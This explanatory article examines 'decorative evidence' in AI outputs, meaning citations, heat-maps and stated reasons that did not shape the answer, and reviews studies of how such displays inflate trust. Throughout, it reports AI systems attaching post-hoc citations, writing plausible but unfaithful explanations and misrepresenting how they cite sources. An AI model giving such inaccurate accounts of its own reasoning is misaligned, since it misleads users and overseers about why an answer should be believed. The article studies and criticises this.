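# Decorative evidence in AI outputs and why people over-trust it

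## What makes displayed evidence decorative

Decorative evidence is material that an AI system presents as support for an answer, even though the answer would have been the same without it. It may be a link, a coloured region in an image or a few sentences of reasoning. People use this material to decide whether to believe the answer, so it matters whether the answer depended on it.

A chatbot asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and links to an encyclopedia article. A program flags a chest scan as probable pneumonia and shows the radiologist part of the left lung in red. A diet app recommends salad for lunch and adds a sentence about why salad suits the user's goals. Most people would assume that the article, the red patch and the stated reason led to these outputs. Sometimes they did, but the screen may look exactly the same when they did not.

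### How the evidence gets onto the screen

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. This training leaves a good deal of factual knowledge in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers call this knowledge parametric memory. It lets a model name Germany's capital without any documents. But the model can also get things wrong or make them up, so developers often add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component finds documents relevant to the question, and the system adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer with those passages available, often adding citations.

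According to Google's May 2026 guide for website owners, Google Search retrieves relevant, up-to-date pages, reviews the information in them to write a response, and shows links to pages that "support the information in the response". The linked pages may support the response without being the ones it was based on. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the causal influence of cited documents a critical, unverified assumption.

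Whether a citation is decorative depends largely on when the system chooses it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes some systems that write the answer first and then look for support, and others that write from retrieved documents but run a new search to find something to cite. Wallat and colleagues consider the citations from both unfaithful by design, because they are chosen too late to have shaped the text. Other systems produce the answer and its citations together. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers a feature that splits a user's documents into sentences and passes them to the model, which cites them as it writes. These citations may reflect what the model used, but Wallat and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed. Citations can also be incomplete. *ProvenAI* (2026) notes that a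 model that receives ten passages and cites two may still have been influenced by the other eight.

The red patch on the scan is part of a saliency map, or heat-map. A procedure scores each part of the image by how much it mattered to the output, and software turns the scores into colours. One method covers a part of the image and records how much the output changes; others calculate the scores from quantities inside the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heat-map as a set of claims about which parts of the input were more relevant to the decision, and such claims can be false.

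Some highlighters mark relevant text whether or not the model relied on it. *Jevidence* (2026), a method for marking passages in text, picks out evidence relevant to the question "regardless of the model's output". *UltraBERT-JEV* (2026) trained a highlighter on sentences labelled as supporting the right answer, and did not measure whether removing the marked sentences would change the model's answer. Such highlights can help a reader find useful passages in the document without reliably showing which ones affected the model's answer.

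Written reasons are the easiest evidence to detach from the decision. The model may write them before or after its answer, and sometimes a different program writes them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate text generator that learns from written examples what a convincing explanation looks like, but nothing ties its text to how the first model decided. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) deliberately created explanations that were not tied to a decision. For each song in a set of old Eurovision entries, they had ChatGPT write one explanation of why it would win and another of why it would lose, each built around a randomly chosen part of the lyrics. One explanation praised the singer's "emotive delivery", although the supposed predictor had only the title, singer, country and lyrics to go on.

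Asking the system how it works does not solve this problem. Google warns in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that its chatbot Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources.

### Existence, support and use

Displayed evidence is anything an AI system shows with an answer to support it. This evidence is causally inert if the system would have given the same answer without what the evidence points to. It is decorative if it is causally inert but the display suggests that the answer relied on it.

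People tend to conflate whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it affected the answer.

The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether the source exists, since a reader can open the link. Wallat and colleagues consider invented references relatively easy to spot, and software can rule them out. Anthropic, for example, says that its citation feature cites only documents the user provided. Checking whether the source supports the claim takes more work, because someone has to read it. A real document may not contain the claim, or the model may cite one document for a claim that appears in another. Many papers use the term "citation correctness" for whether a source supports the claim it is cited for.

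A reader can't tell whether a model used a source by reading the answer and the source. Someone has to change the source and run the system again, or look inside the model. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and checked which version the model reported. In the four larger models of the six they tested, claims from memory carried citations about as often as claims from the passages. An automatic check of whether the passages supported a claim did no better than chance at distinguishing claims from memory from claims drawn from the passages.

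*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction between corroborative attributions, which name sources that support an output, and contributive attributions, which name sources that influenced it. But the paper uses "influence" to mean the effect of training documents, not of pages fetched to answer one question.

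A model can cite a source that supports its answer but that it didn't use, or use a source that doesn't support its answer. Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with the question about Germany's capital, and the table follows their four cases. The parliament page is an invented example.

| | The model used the page | The model did not use the page |
|---|---|---|
| **The page supports the claim** | The page contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the model took its answer from there. | The page contains the same sentence, but the model answered from memory and then found a page that agreed. |
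| **The page does not support the claim** | The page reports only that the German parliament sits in Berlin, and the model inferred the capital from that. | The page is about Berlin's night-life, and the model cited it because the word "Berlin" occurs in it. |

Anyone who reads the night-life page can see that it doesn't support the answer. It is much harder to detect when a page supports the answer but the model never used it, because the answer and citation look the same as they would if the model had relied on the page.

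### What decorative evidence is not

A fabricated source cannot have shaped an answer, because it does not exist. But the main problem is the fabrication, which anyone who looks for the source can discover. Decorative evidence is harder to detect when the link opens and the page looks fine.

Weak evidence that the model did use is nearly the opposite of decorative evidence. If a chatbot copies a medical claim from an anonymous forum post and cites the post, the citation shows where the claim came from and gives the reader good reason to doubt it.

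The last related concept is the plausible but unfaithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. The danger may be greatest when the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

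Training may make language models more likely to produce decorative explanations. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, suspect that tuning models on human feedback works against faithful self-explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and their substitute measures can give different results.

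Decorative evidence is one of several ways an explanation can be unfaithful. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan and gives the applicant's income as the reason, but leaves out the postcode, which counted for more. That explanation is unfaithful and seriously misleading, but the income figure isn't decorative, because it did influence the decision.

"Decorative evidence" is an umbrella description and not an established technical term. Several published labels cover parts of the same ground:

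- Placebic explanation: a sentence with the form of a justification that conveys no information about how the system decided, studied by Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*.
- Empty explanation: much the same thing in Weller (2017), in *Transparency*, who worried that companies might use it to "soothe users".
- Bogus explanation: an explanation that Spillner and colleagues define as plausible with zero faithfulness.
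- Trust junk: a visualization with no meaningful connection to the model or its data that serves to raise trust, in the definition of Wall, Matzen and colleagues, in *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*.
- Post-rationalized citation: a citation to a source that the model found only after it had its answer from memory, a term from Wallat and colleagues.

Some examples fit the idea of decorative evidence only loosely. The nutrition app that Eiband and colleagues built for their study told some users that they would do best with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That is true, and the recommendation did in a sense depend on it, so the explanation is more vacuous than inert. Trust junk can also consist of accurate figures. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) surrounded a model that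 used only race and gender with correct data about other things.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a chatbot answers from memory, and the system then searches the web and attaches a page that is true, relevant and in full agreement. The page played no part in producing the answer, but whether it is decorative depends on how it is labeled. Gemini once had a double-check button that ran a Google search on the chatbot's statements and marked in green those for which it found similar content. Google told users that the accompanying link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response". With that notice, the link is not decorative, even if it played no part in the answer. The same link would be decorative if it appeared behind a footnote number without the notice.

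Later wording is easier to misunderstand. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* says the links behind the "Sources" button may include content related to parts of the response, which leaves open whether the response drew on any of them. For Google's search engine, *AI features and your website* said, in a passage since replaced, that the company's models identify more supporting pages while a response is being written. Some links on such a list may have informed the answer and others may have been added during writing, but the reader cannot tell which.

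Suppose the program puts the probability of pneumonia at 91%, and at 90% once someone covers the red patch. The patch had an effect, so it is not inert under a strict reading of the definition. But a radiologist who sees a solid red area will suppose that the diagnosis depended on it, when covering it lowered the probability by only one percentage point. It seems right to call this highlight badly unfaithful and close to decorative. Almost no highlight would count as inert under the strict reading, because almost any change to an image moves a large model's output a little.

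Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree. An explanation simplifies the process it explains, so it loses information and will depart from what the model did on some inputs. Since researchers can always find a counterexample, Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that asking whether a method is faithful, yes or no, is unproductive, and that researchers should ask how faithful it is for a given model, task or input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the same view and accepts that the results of any test will be graded too.

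The closest published use of the word "decorative" already works on such a scale. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score single steps in the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. They slightly alter the numbers in a step, make the model answer at once, and record how far its confidence in its original answer moves. They do this with the earlier steps intact and again with the earlier steps altered as well, and average the size of the two changes:

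score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Steps count as decorative if they score 0.005 or less, meaning an average shift of at most half a percentage point. The mean score was around 0.03 on one small model's answers to competition mathematics problems, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Because so many steps score near zero, with a long tail above them, where to set the cut-off is partly a matter of judgment.

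Measuring twice also addresses a weakness in the plain definition. If two retrieved pages both give Berlin as the capital, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, and it would be odd to conclude that neither mattered. Similarly, the model may have relied on a page even though its memory would have supplied the same answer without it. An unchanged answer therefore suggests that a page was inert but does not quite prove it. This is one reason to substitute a false fact, as Abbas and colleagues do, instead of deleting the page. If the false fact appears in the answer, the model used the page.

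Evidence that the model did not use may still be worth having. If the encyclopedia is reliable and the reader opens the article, the reader learns that Berlin is the capital, however the model produced its answer. Abbas and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in holding that a passage lacks confirmatory power when it agrees with a claim it did not produce. But the reader cannot treat the link alone as a sign that the model consulted the article.

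Highlights can also be useful by accident. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would find the marked words more convincing than the marked punctuation, so they would accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones, even though the highlights reflect nothing about how the model decided.

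## How much belief displayed evidence deserves, and how over-trust is measured

How much displayed evidence should raise belief in an answer depends on how much more often such evidence appears with right answers than with wrong ones. Faithfulness alone does not determine this, since even unfaithful highlights can help a reader tell the two apart.

### How far evidence should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new information comes in, makes this exact. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 80% is 4 to 1:

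odds after = odds before × P(evidence shown | answer right) / P(evidence shown | answer wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. When the ratio equals 1, the evidence should not change belief, however impressive it looks.

In an invented example, a chatbot gets 80% of some kind of question right, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If it attaches citations to 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, seeing a citation is no reason to believe an answer more. If only 70% of the wrong answers carry citations, a right answer is 95/70, or about 1.36, times as likely to have one as a wrong answer, and a citation should raise belief a little. Suppose the reader then opens the source, and that sources back the claim for 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Finding support triples the original odds to 12 to 1, and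 finding no support cuts them to about 0.57 to 1.

| What the reader learns | How often, if the answer is right | How often, if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A citation is there | 95% | 95% | 1 | 80% |
| A citation is there | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | about 84% |
| The source supports the claim | 90% | 30% | 3 | about 92% |
| The source does not support it | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | about 36% |

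Opening the source is worth the trouble because the check can fail. In this example it fails for 22 answers in 100, and 14 of those 22 are wrong. A reader who becomes 92% confident on seeing the link, without opening it, is treating the answer as if someone had checked it. With a real chatbot, the right level of confidence would depend on how often its citations support its answers, which readers seldom know. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when the support is weak.

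In an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people made better decisions when an AI's confidence in each answer was a better guide to whether that answer was right. The experimenters varied how well confidence separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, while holding its accuracy at 66%. The 110 participants got about 55% of the answers right on their own. With the AI's advice, they got 67% right when its confidence was uninformative and 78% when it separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly.

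A change in belief also has no value unless it changes a decision. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it improves the decisions people make with it. In one of their examples, a doctor is considering a biopsy, which is worthwhile whenever disease is more likely than not. A heat-map that moves the doctor's estimate from 80% to 84% has no value, because the biopsy goes ahead either way. A finding that lowered the estimate to 36% would change the decision.

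### Does inert evidence deserve any trust?

It is tempting to think that evidence the model never used should count for nothing. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Displayed evidence should raise belief in an answer only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones.
2. Causally inert evidence had no effect on the answer.
3. Evidence that had no effect on the answer appears as often with wrong answers as with right ones.
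4. So causally inert evidence should not raise belief in the answer.

The first premise follows from Bayes' rule, and the second is the definition of "inert". The third is the problem, because evidence can accompany right answers without having produced them. A search engine finds pages more easily for well-documented facts, and a model is also more likely to recall those facts correctly. Cited answers may therefore be better on average, even if the model wrote them all from memory. An unused source can also confirm a claim for a reader who opens it, as with the encyclopedia article on Berlin.

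An explanation can be inert and still be informative, as *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) happens to illustrate. In its experiment, a system called SAL3 made random predictions about things like a person's stroke risk or the next day's rain, and a separate algorithm then wrote a justification from real data. One justification for a low-risk prediction was that 86.36% of people with similar values were also at low risk. The figure was inert, since the prediction was random, but it is still a decent reason to think that the person's risk is low. When too few similar cases agreed with the prediction, the algorithm instead listed the values that would have to change for the prediction to change. Across the experiment's 12 cases, the first kind of explanation accompanied four of the six right predictions and two of the six wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of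 2. The cases were few and hand-picked, so they show that an inert explanation can be informative but prove little about such explanations in general.

A source the model didn't use can support an answer more strongly than one it did. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the model's memory is right 80% of the time and a website is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the model copies its answer from the website, the answer is 90% likely to be right. If the model answers from memory and the website agrees, the answer is about 97% likely to be right, because both would have to be wrong together. In practice, the errors are rarely that independent, since the model may have learned the fact from the same website during training. The benefit also shrinks if the system keeps searching until it finds a page that agrees, because it could find such a page for many wrong answers too.

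The argument does succeed against evidence that a system could have supplied equally well for the opposite answer. A reader who sees one of Spillner and colleagues' paired Eurovision explanations learns nothing about the song's chances from the existence of an explanation. If evidence is inert, the reader also can't trust the answer on the grounds that the model got it from a good source. The reader then needs another reason, such as the past accuracy of the system's cited answers or the text of the source itself.

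Guo and colleagues prove that if a program calculates an explanation from a model's input and prediction, an ideal reasoner who already has both gains nothing from the explanation, even a perfectly faithful one, because it contains no new information. Such an explanation can still help people, because they are not ideal reasoners. A radiologist, for example, may overlook a shadow on a scan until a heat-map points to it. The proof also doesn't cover a web page that adds facts found in neither the question nor the answer.

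Researchers can separately estimate how much an explanation reveals on its own. Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays to calculate how much an ideal reasoner could gain from seeing only the explanation. Showing a similar earlier patient was more useful than two common methods of scoring which features mattered, but all three were far less useful than the patient's full data.

### Measuring over-trust

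In experiments on displayed evidence, "trust" can refer to several different measures. The easiest to collect is a trust rating, in which people rate how much they agree with a statement such as "I trust this AI". Agreement is the share of the AI's answers that people accept. Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Discrimination is how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

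Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that went beyond ratings and simple agreement, and found that even these had no settled way of measuring reliance. Thirteen reported over-reliance, eight reported under-reliance, and ten used a newer measure of how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice. Twenty of the 22 used novices as participants, which makes the results harder to generalise to doctors or lawyers.

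Counting how often people accept an AI's answers does not show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. Someone who already believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia may accept an AI's false claim that it is without being influenced by the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) holds that researchers cannot infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. It counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and abandons it for the AI's wrong one. To measure that, experimenters have to ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, as most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did.

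A second invented example shows how these measures can diverge. An AI gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and people accept or reject each one. Without displayed evidence, they accept 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With it, those rates rise to 80% and 60%. A decision is correct if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| | Without evidence | With evidence |
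|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 70 | 49 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Agreement, out of 100 | 61 | 74 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 67 | 68 |
| d-prime | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The evidence slightly increased the number of correct decisions because it made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, and most answers were right. Accepting all 100 answers unread would have produced 70 correct decisions, more than either group made. But with the evidence, accepted errors rose by half, from 12 to 18, and the share of errors among accepted answers rose from about 20% to 24%. If accepting a wrong answer does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, total harm rose from 45 units to 50.

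The last row of the table comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The idea is that each answer strikes a person as more or less sound, and the person accepts those above some cut-off. Right answers seem sounder on average, but the two groups overlap. D-prime is the distance between the averages, in standard deviations:

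d-prime = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For instance, z(0.50) is 0, because half the curve lies below its middle. The formula assumes that both groups follow bell curves of equal width. For the example it gives:

without evidence: z(0.70) − z(0.40) = 0.524 − (−0.253) ≈ 0.78

with evidence: z(0.80) − z(0.60) = 0.842 − 0.253 ≈ 0.59

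A d-prime of 0 means that people accept right and wrong answers equally often. The theory also measures where people set their cut-off, using the response bias, c, which is minus half the sum of the two z values. A negative c means a leaning towards acceptance. Here c goes from about −0.14 to −0.55. So the evidence made people readier to accept answers and worse at telling which ones to accept. Measuring agreement alone would not have separated these two effects.

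Counting every accepted wrong answer as over-reliance also penalizes readers who judged sensibly. A reader who checks a source and reaches 92% confidence is right to accept the answer, but will still be wrong about 8% of the time. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare participants with an ideal reasoner who has the same information and chooses between the person's own answer and the AI's. They then calculate how well that reasoner would score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The difference between the reasoner's free and forced scores is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. The remaining gap between the forced score and the participants' own is the loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

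They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help and suspected that explanations had failed to improve decisions because people over-relied on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal reasoner would, but this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more. The ideal reasoner is a demanding standard, especially when calculated from the same experiment's results, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusion. For displayed evidence, this implies that a warning which only makes people more sceptical of every answer would have recovered little of the lost performance.

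People can also follow AI too rarely. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Put into the formula, those rates give a d-prime of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which means people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and leaned strongly towards rejecting it. Four of the datasets also included conditions with explanations, which did not clearly improve discrimination overall. Committing to an answer first may make people less willing to change it, so the figures may not apply to someone who reads a chatbot's answer before forming a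 view.

### When ratings and behaviour disagree

A trust rating measures a person's attitude toward a system, but not whether they rely on its output. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together. In the experiment with SAL3, 162 participants made their own prediction, saw the system's, and could then keep or change theirs. Half also saw a justification for SAL3's prediction. Sadeghi and colleagues found that justifications multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by about 2.7 and the odds of switching to SAL3's prediction by about 2.2. The second estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). It also pools switches to right and wrong predictions, so it shows that people agreed with SAL3 more often, but not whether they got worse at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones.

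*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker mismatch between how people rate a chatbot and how they act on its advice. Undergraduates answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer on the first four, and the experimenters revealed the correct answer after each conversation. These students later rated the chatbot's reliability at 2.5 out of 7. Yet on the fifth question 61% of them switched from their own answer to the chatbot's, even though, with only two options, the sensible response to an adviser that is always wrong is to pick the other answer.

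The fifth question was one the student had felt least sure about, which probably explains part of this. In a later experiment that ended on a question students had answered correctly and with high confidence, an always-wrong chatbot persuaded only 21% of them. Ratings and behaviour mostly moved together across the four experiments, and where they differed, the ratings usually reflected the adviser's quality better. Students who received no feedback still noticed that the accurate chatbot had made fewer mistakes, but they did not follow it any more than the inaccurate one. The chatbot was trying to persuade students in conversation, so these experiments don't measure the effect of a citation or a heat-map. They do show that people can give a system a low trust rating and still accept what it tells them.

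Other studies offer weaker evidence of the same pattern. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained of AI's invented facts and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust, and only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether people followed its advice. The link was weak. When that trust was one standard deviation higher, reliance was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. Chat logs can't provide the missing evidence, because they record what users type next but mostly not what they believe or go on to do.

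### Proxy tasks

Researchers sometimes test explanations by asking people to predict what the AI will output. This proxy task stands in for the decision the AI is supposed to help with. It forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a real decision can ignore it.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran both kinds of task with the same 24 photographs of food. In the proxy task, 183 people saw how much fat each plate contained and guessed whether a simulated AI would put the fat content above a given level. In the real task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The explanations either showed four plates that the AI classed as similar or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

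People doing the proxy task trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates than when it listed ingredients (3.55 versus 3.40 on a five-point scale). In the real task the order reversed, with ingredient lists at 3.68 and similar plates at 3.44. The differences are small, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. A designer who relied on the proxy task would have picked the explanation that people trusted less in the real task.

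People placed more trust in the ingredient lists, but the similar plates would have been the better choice. When the AI was wrong, people shown similar plates answered correctly 63% of the time, against 48% for those shown ingredient lists. For example, a photograph of sweet potato fries beside a plate of churros makes the AI's mistake fairly easy to see. When the AI was right, the two groups did about equally well, at 78% and 81%. Because each question had two possible answers, these averages convert into approximate d-primes of 1.10 for the similar plates and 0.83 for the ingredient lists.

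Trust and accuracy can rise together. Adding either kind of explanation to a recommendation raised average trust from 3.17 to 3.56 and the share of correct answers from 68% to 74%. But a trust rating could not have shown which of the two explanations was better at exposing errors.

Asking people to think aloud may also change the result. In a follow-up, 11 people did the real task while describing their thoughts, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants examine the explanations more carefully than they otherwise would have.

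## Explanations that carry no information

Researchers can test whether people respond to an explanation's content by removing that content and keeping the form. Psychologists did this with everyday requests decades before anyone tried it with AI.

### The copying machine

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, experimented on 120 people using a library copying machine at the City University of New York. Just before each person put money in, an experimenter walked up and asked to go first, using one of three wordings:

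- No reason: "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?"
- Empty reason: the same request, plus "because I have to make copies".
- Real reason: the same request, plus "because I'm in a rush".

Anyone who asks to use a copying machine has to make copies, so the second wording gives the listener no new information. The experimenter asked to copy either 5 or 20 pages. The favour counted as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and large if they had fewer. The table gives the share of people who agreed.

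| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small favour** | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| **Large favour** | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for large ones. Langer and colleagues argue that people follow a familiar script of agreeing to a favour when it comes with a reason, and only consider the reason itself when agreeing would inconvenience them.

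Popular retellings usually leave out the large favours and conclude that the word "because" persuades people no matter what follows it. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, showed how imprecise the study's estimates are. In the famous result, 14 out of 15 people agreed when given an empty reason, compared with 9 out of 15 given no reason. The difference is 33 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in such a figure) of 14 points. Across small and large favours together, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. The difference in its effect between small and large favours is also uncertain, at 33 points with a standard error of 19.

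Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed results. Valerie Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, also sent experimenters to copying machines, with partly different wordings, and did not reproduce the finding. People in her first study agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reasons. Gelman reports that Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

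Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, knew of only one published direct replication, by Key and colleagues. It found that empty reasons raised compliance by 0.67 standard deviations and real ones by 0.69, although the experimenters had to exclude 34 of their 163 participants. Looser replications found smaller effects.

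In their own trial, Heino and colleagues sent 280 Finnish vocational students daily text messages about wearing an activity monitor. Half of the students got messages that opened with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". Both groups wore the monitor for about the same time, and the data ruled out an effect much larger than 0.3 standard deviations. The reasons carried a little information, and the students had already agreed to take part, so the trial was more a test of whether giving reasons helps in general than a repeat of the 1978 experiment.

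The idea that people accept explanations with no information when a decision takes little effort is plausible but weakly supported. It is relevant to AI because accepting a chatbot's answer to a minor question takes about as little effort as letting someone copy five pages.

### Placebo explanations in software

Eiband and colleagues tried to recreate the small favour with their nutrition app. Thirty people with IT backgrounds used a mock-up of the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. It recommended salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebo explanations, such as a request for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The last ten read how the app supposedly used those details to calculate calories and nutritional values, along with the stated certainty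 of each recommendation.

Two of the ten people who received no explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who received placebo explanations and all ten who received real ones. Four people in each of the groups that received explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without them did.

With ten people per group, only very large differences mean much. If the placebo text had no effect, a gap as large as two people versus nine would appear in fewer than one in a hundred experiments, and a gap as large as none versus four in about nine in a hundred. This is fair evidence that the placebo raised stated trust, but only a hint that it changed what people chose. The experiment can't show that placebo and real explanations work equally well, because four out of ten in both groups is compatible with a true difference of about 40 percentage points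 in either direction. Eiband and colleagues were careful only to describe their results.

The placebo text also had some content, namely the claim that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people who chose salad after reading the text said they wanted the best possible result for the mother.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger test, with 63 people in each of three groups. Participants chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start drawing Social Security, the state pension. They practised on ten cases, seeing the best answer after each, then did ten more without help. During practice, one group also read useful explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Another read placebo explanations, which amounted to little more than stating that filing at the best age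 brings the most money.

In the test, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the placebo group and 2.87 years for people who had read no explanations. Yet the placebo group was as satisfied with the AI as the group given useful explanations, so people apparently took empty explanations for good ones. The placebo group was not detectably more satisfied with the practice session than the group without explanations. The experiment did not measure trust.

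The earlier studies that Shymanski and colleagues review have just as mixed results. In an experiment by Bingjie Liu, placebo explanations raised trust when people believed a human had written them, but not when they believed a machine had. In another, by Pias and colleagues, placebo explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Quality Without Usefulness* that adding text to a forecast raised readers' confidence whether or not the text had useful content, but they used language models in place of human readers.

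### True data about the wrong thing

Unlike placebo explanations, which contain almost no information, trust junk may contain a great deal of true information, none of it about how the model decides. Wall and colleagues, who introduced the term "trust junk", compared trust-building techniques, such as showing where a model came from or adding more views of the data, to knobs that a designer can turn too far. They did not test this idea, but Correll and colleagues did in July 2026.

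Researchers used records of about 20,000 people who sat the American bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise, to build a model that predicted failure for every Black man and success for everybody else. The model was discriminatory, and it was also less accurate than simply predicting that every candidate would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the simpler rule.

Each participant judged whether eight candidates would pass, with the model's prediction in view. What else they saw depended on their group:

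- Baseline (28 people): the candidate's profile and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system.
- Model (27 people): all of that, plus statistics on the model's accuracy.
- Everything (28 people): all of that, plus charts of how the candidate's scores compared with other people's, and short profiles of the three most similar past candidates.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% in the other two groups. Correll and colleagues found that they also followed the model more often when it was wrong, 89.3% of the time against 75.3%. People would have reached some of the same answers on their own, but the displays were assigned at random, so the extra material probably caused the 13-point difference in agreement. Trust ratings were also higher in the group that saw everything, at 25.3 against 16.8 in the baseline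 group.

The effect on perceived fairness was narrower. The baseline group rated the model's fairness towards different races at 3.9 out of 7, while both other groups rated it at 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. Their averages leaned the same way, but this is weak evidence with fewer than 30 people in each group. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group raised problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups.

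Correll and colleagues designed the display around several possible reasons why accurate data might mislead people. An accuracy of 93.7% looks good to someone who doesn't know how many candidates pass. A profile listing grades, test scores and class rank suggests that the model weighed them, when it used only race and gender. A reader who sees a predicted failure beside a low score can easily assume that the score explains the prediction. The profiles of similar candidates showed whether those people had actually passed but left out the model's predictions for them, which hid the fact that it would have predicted failure for every Black man among them.

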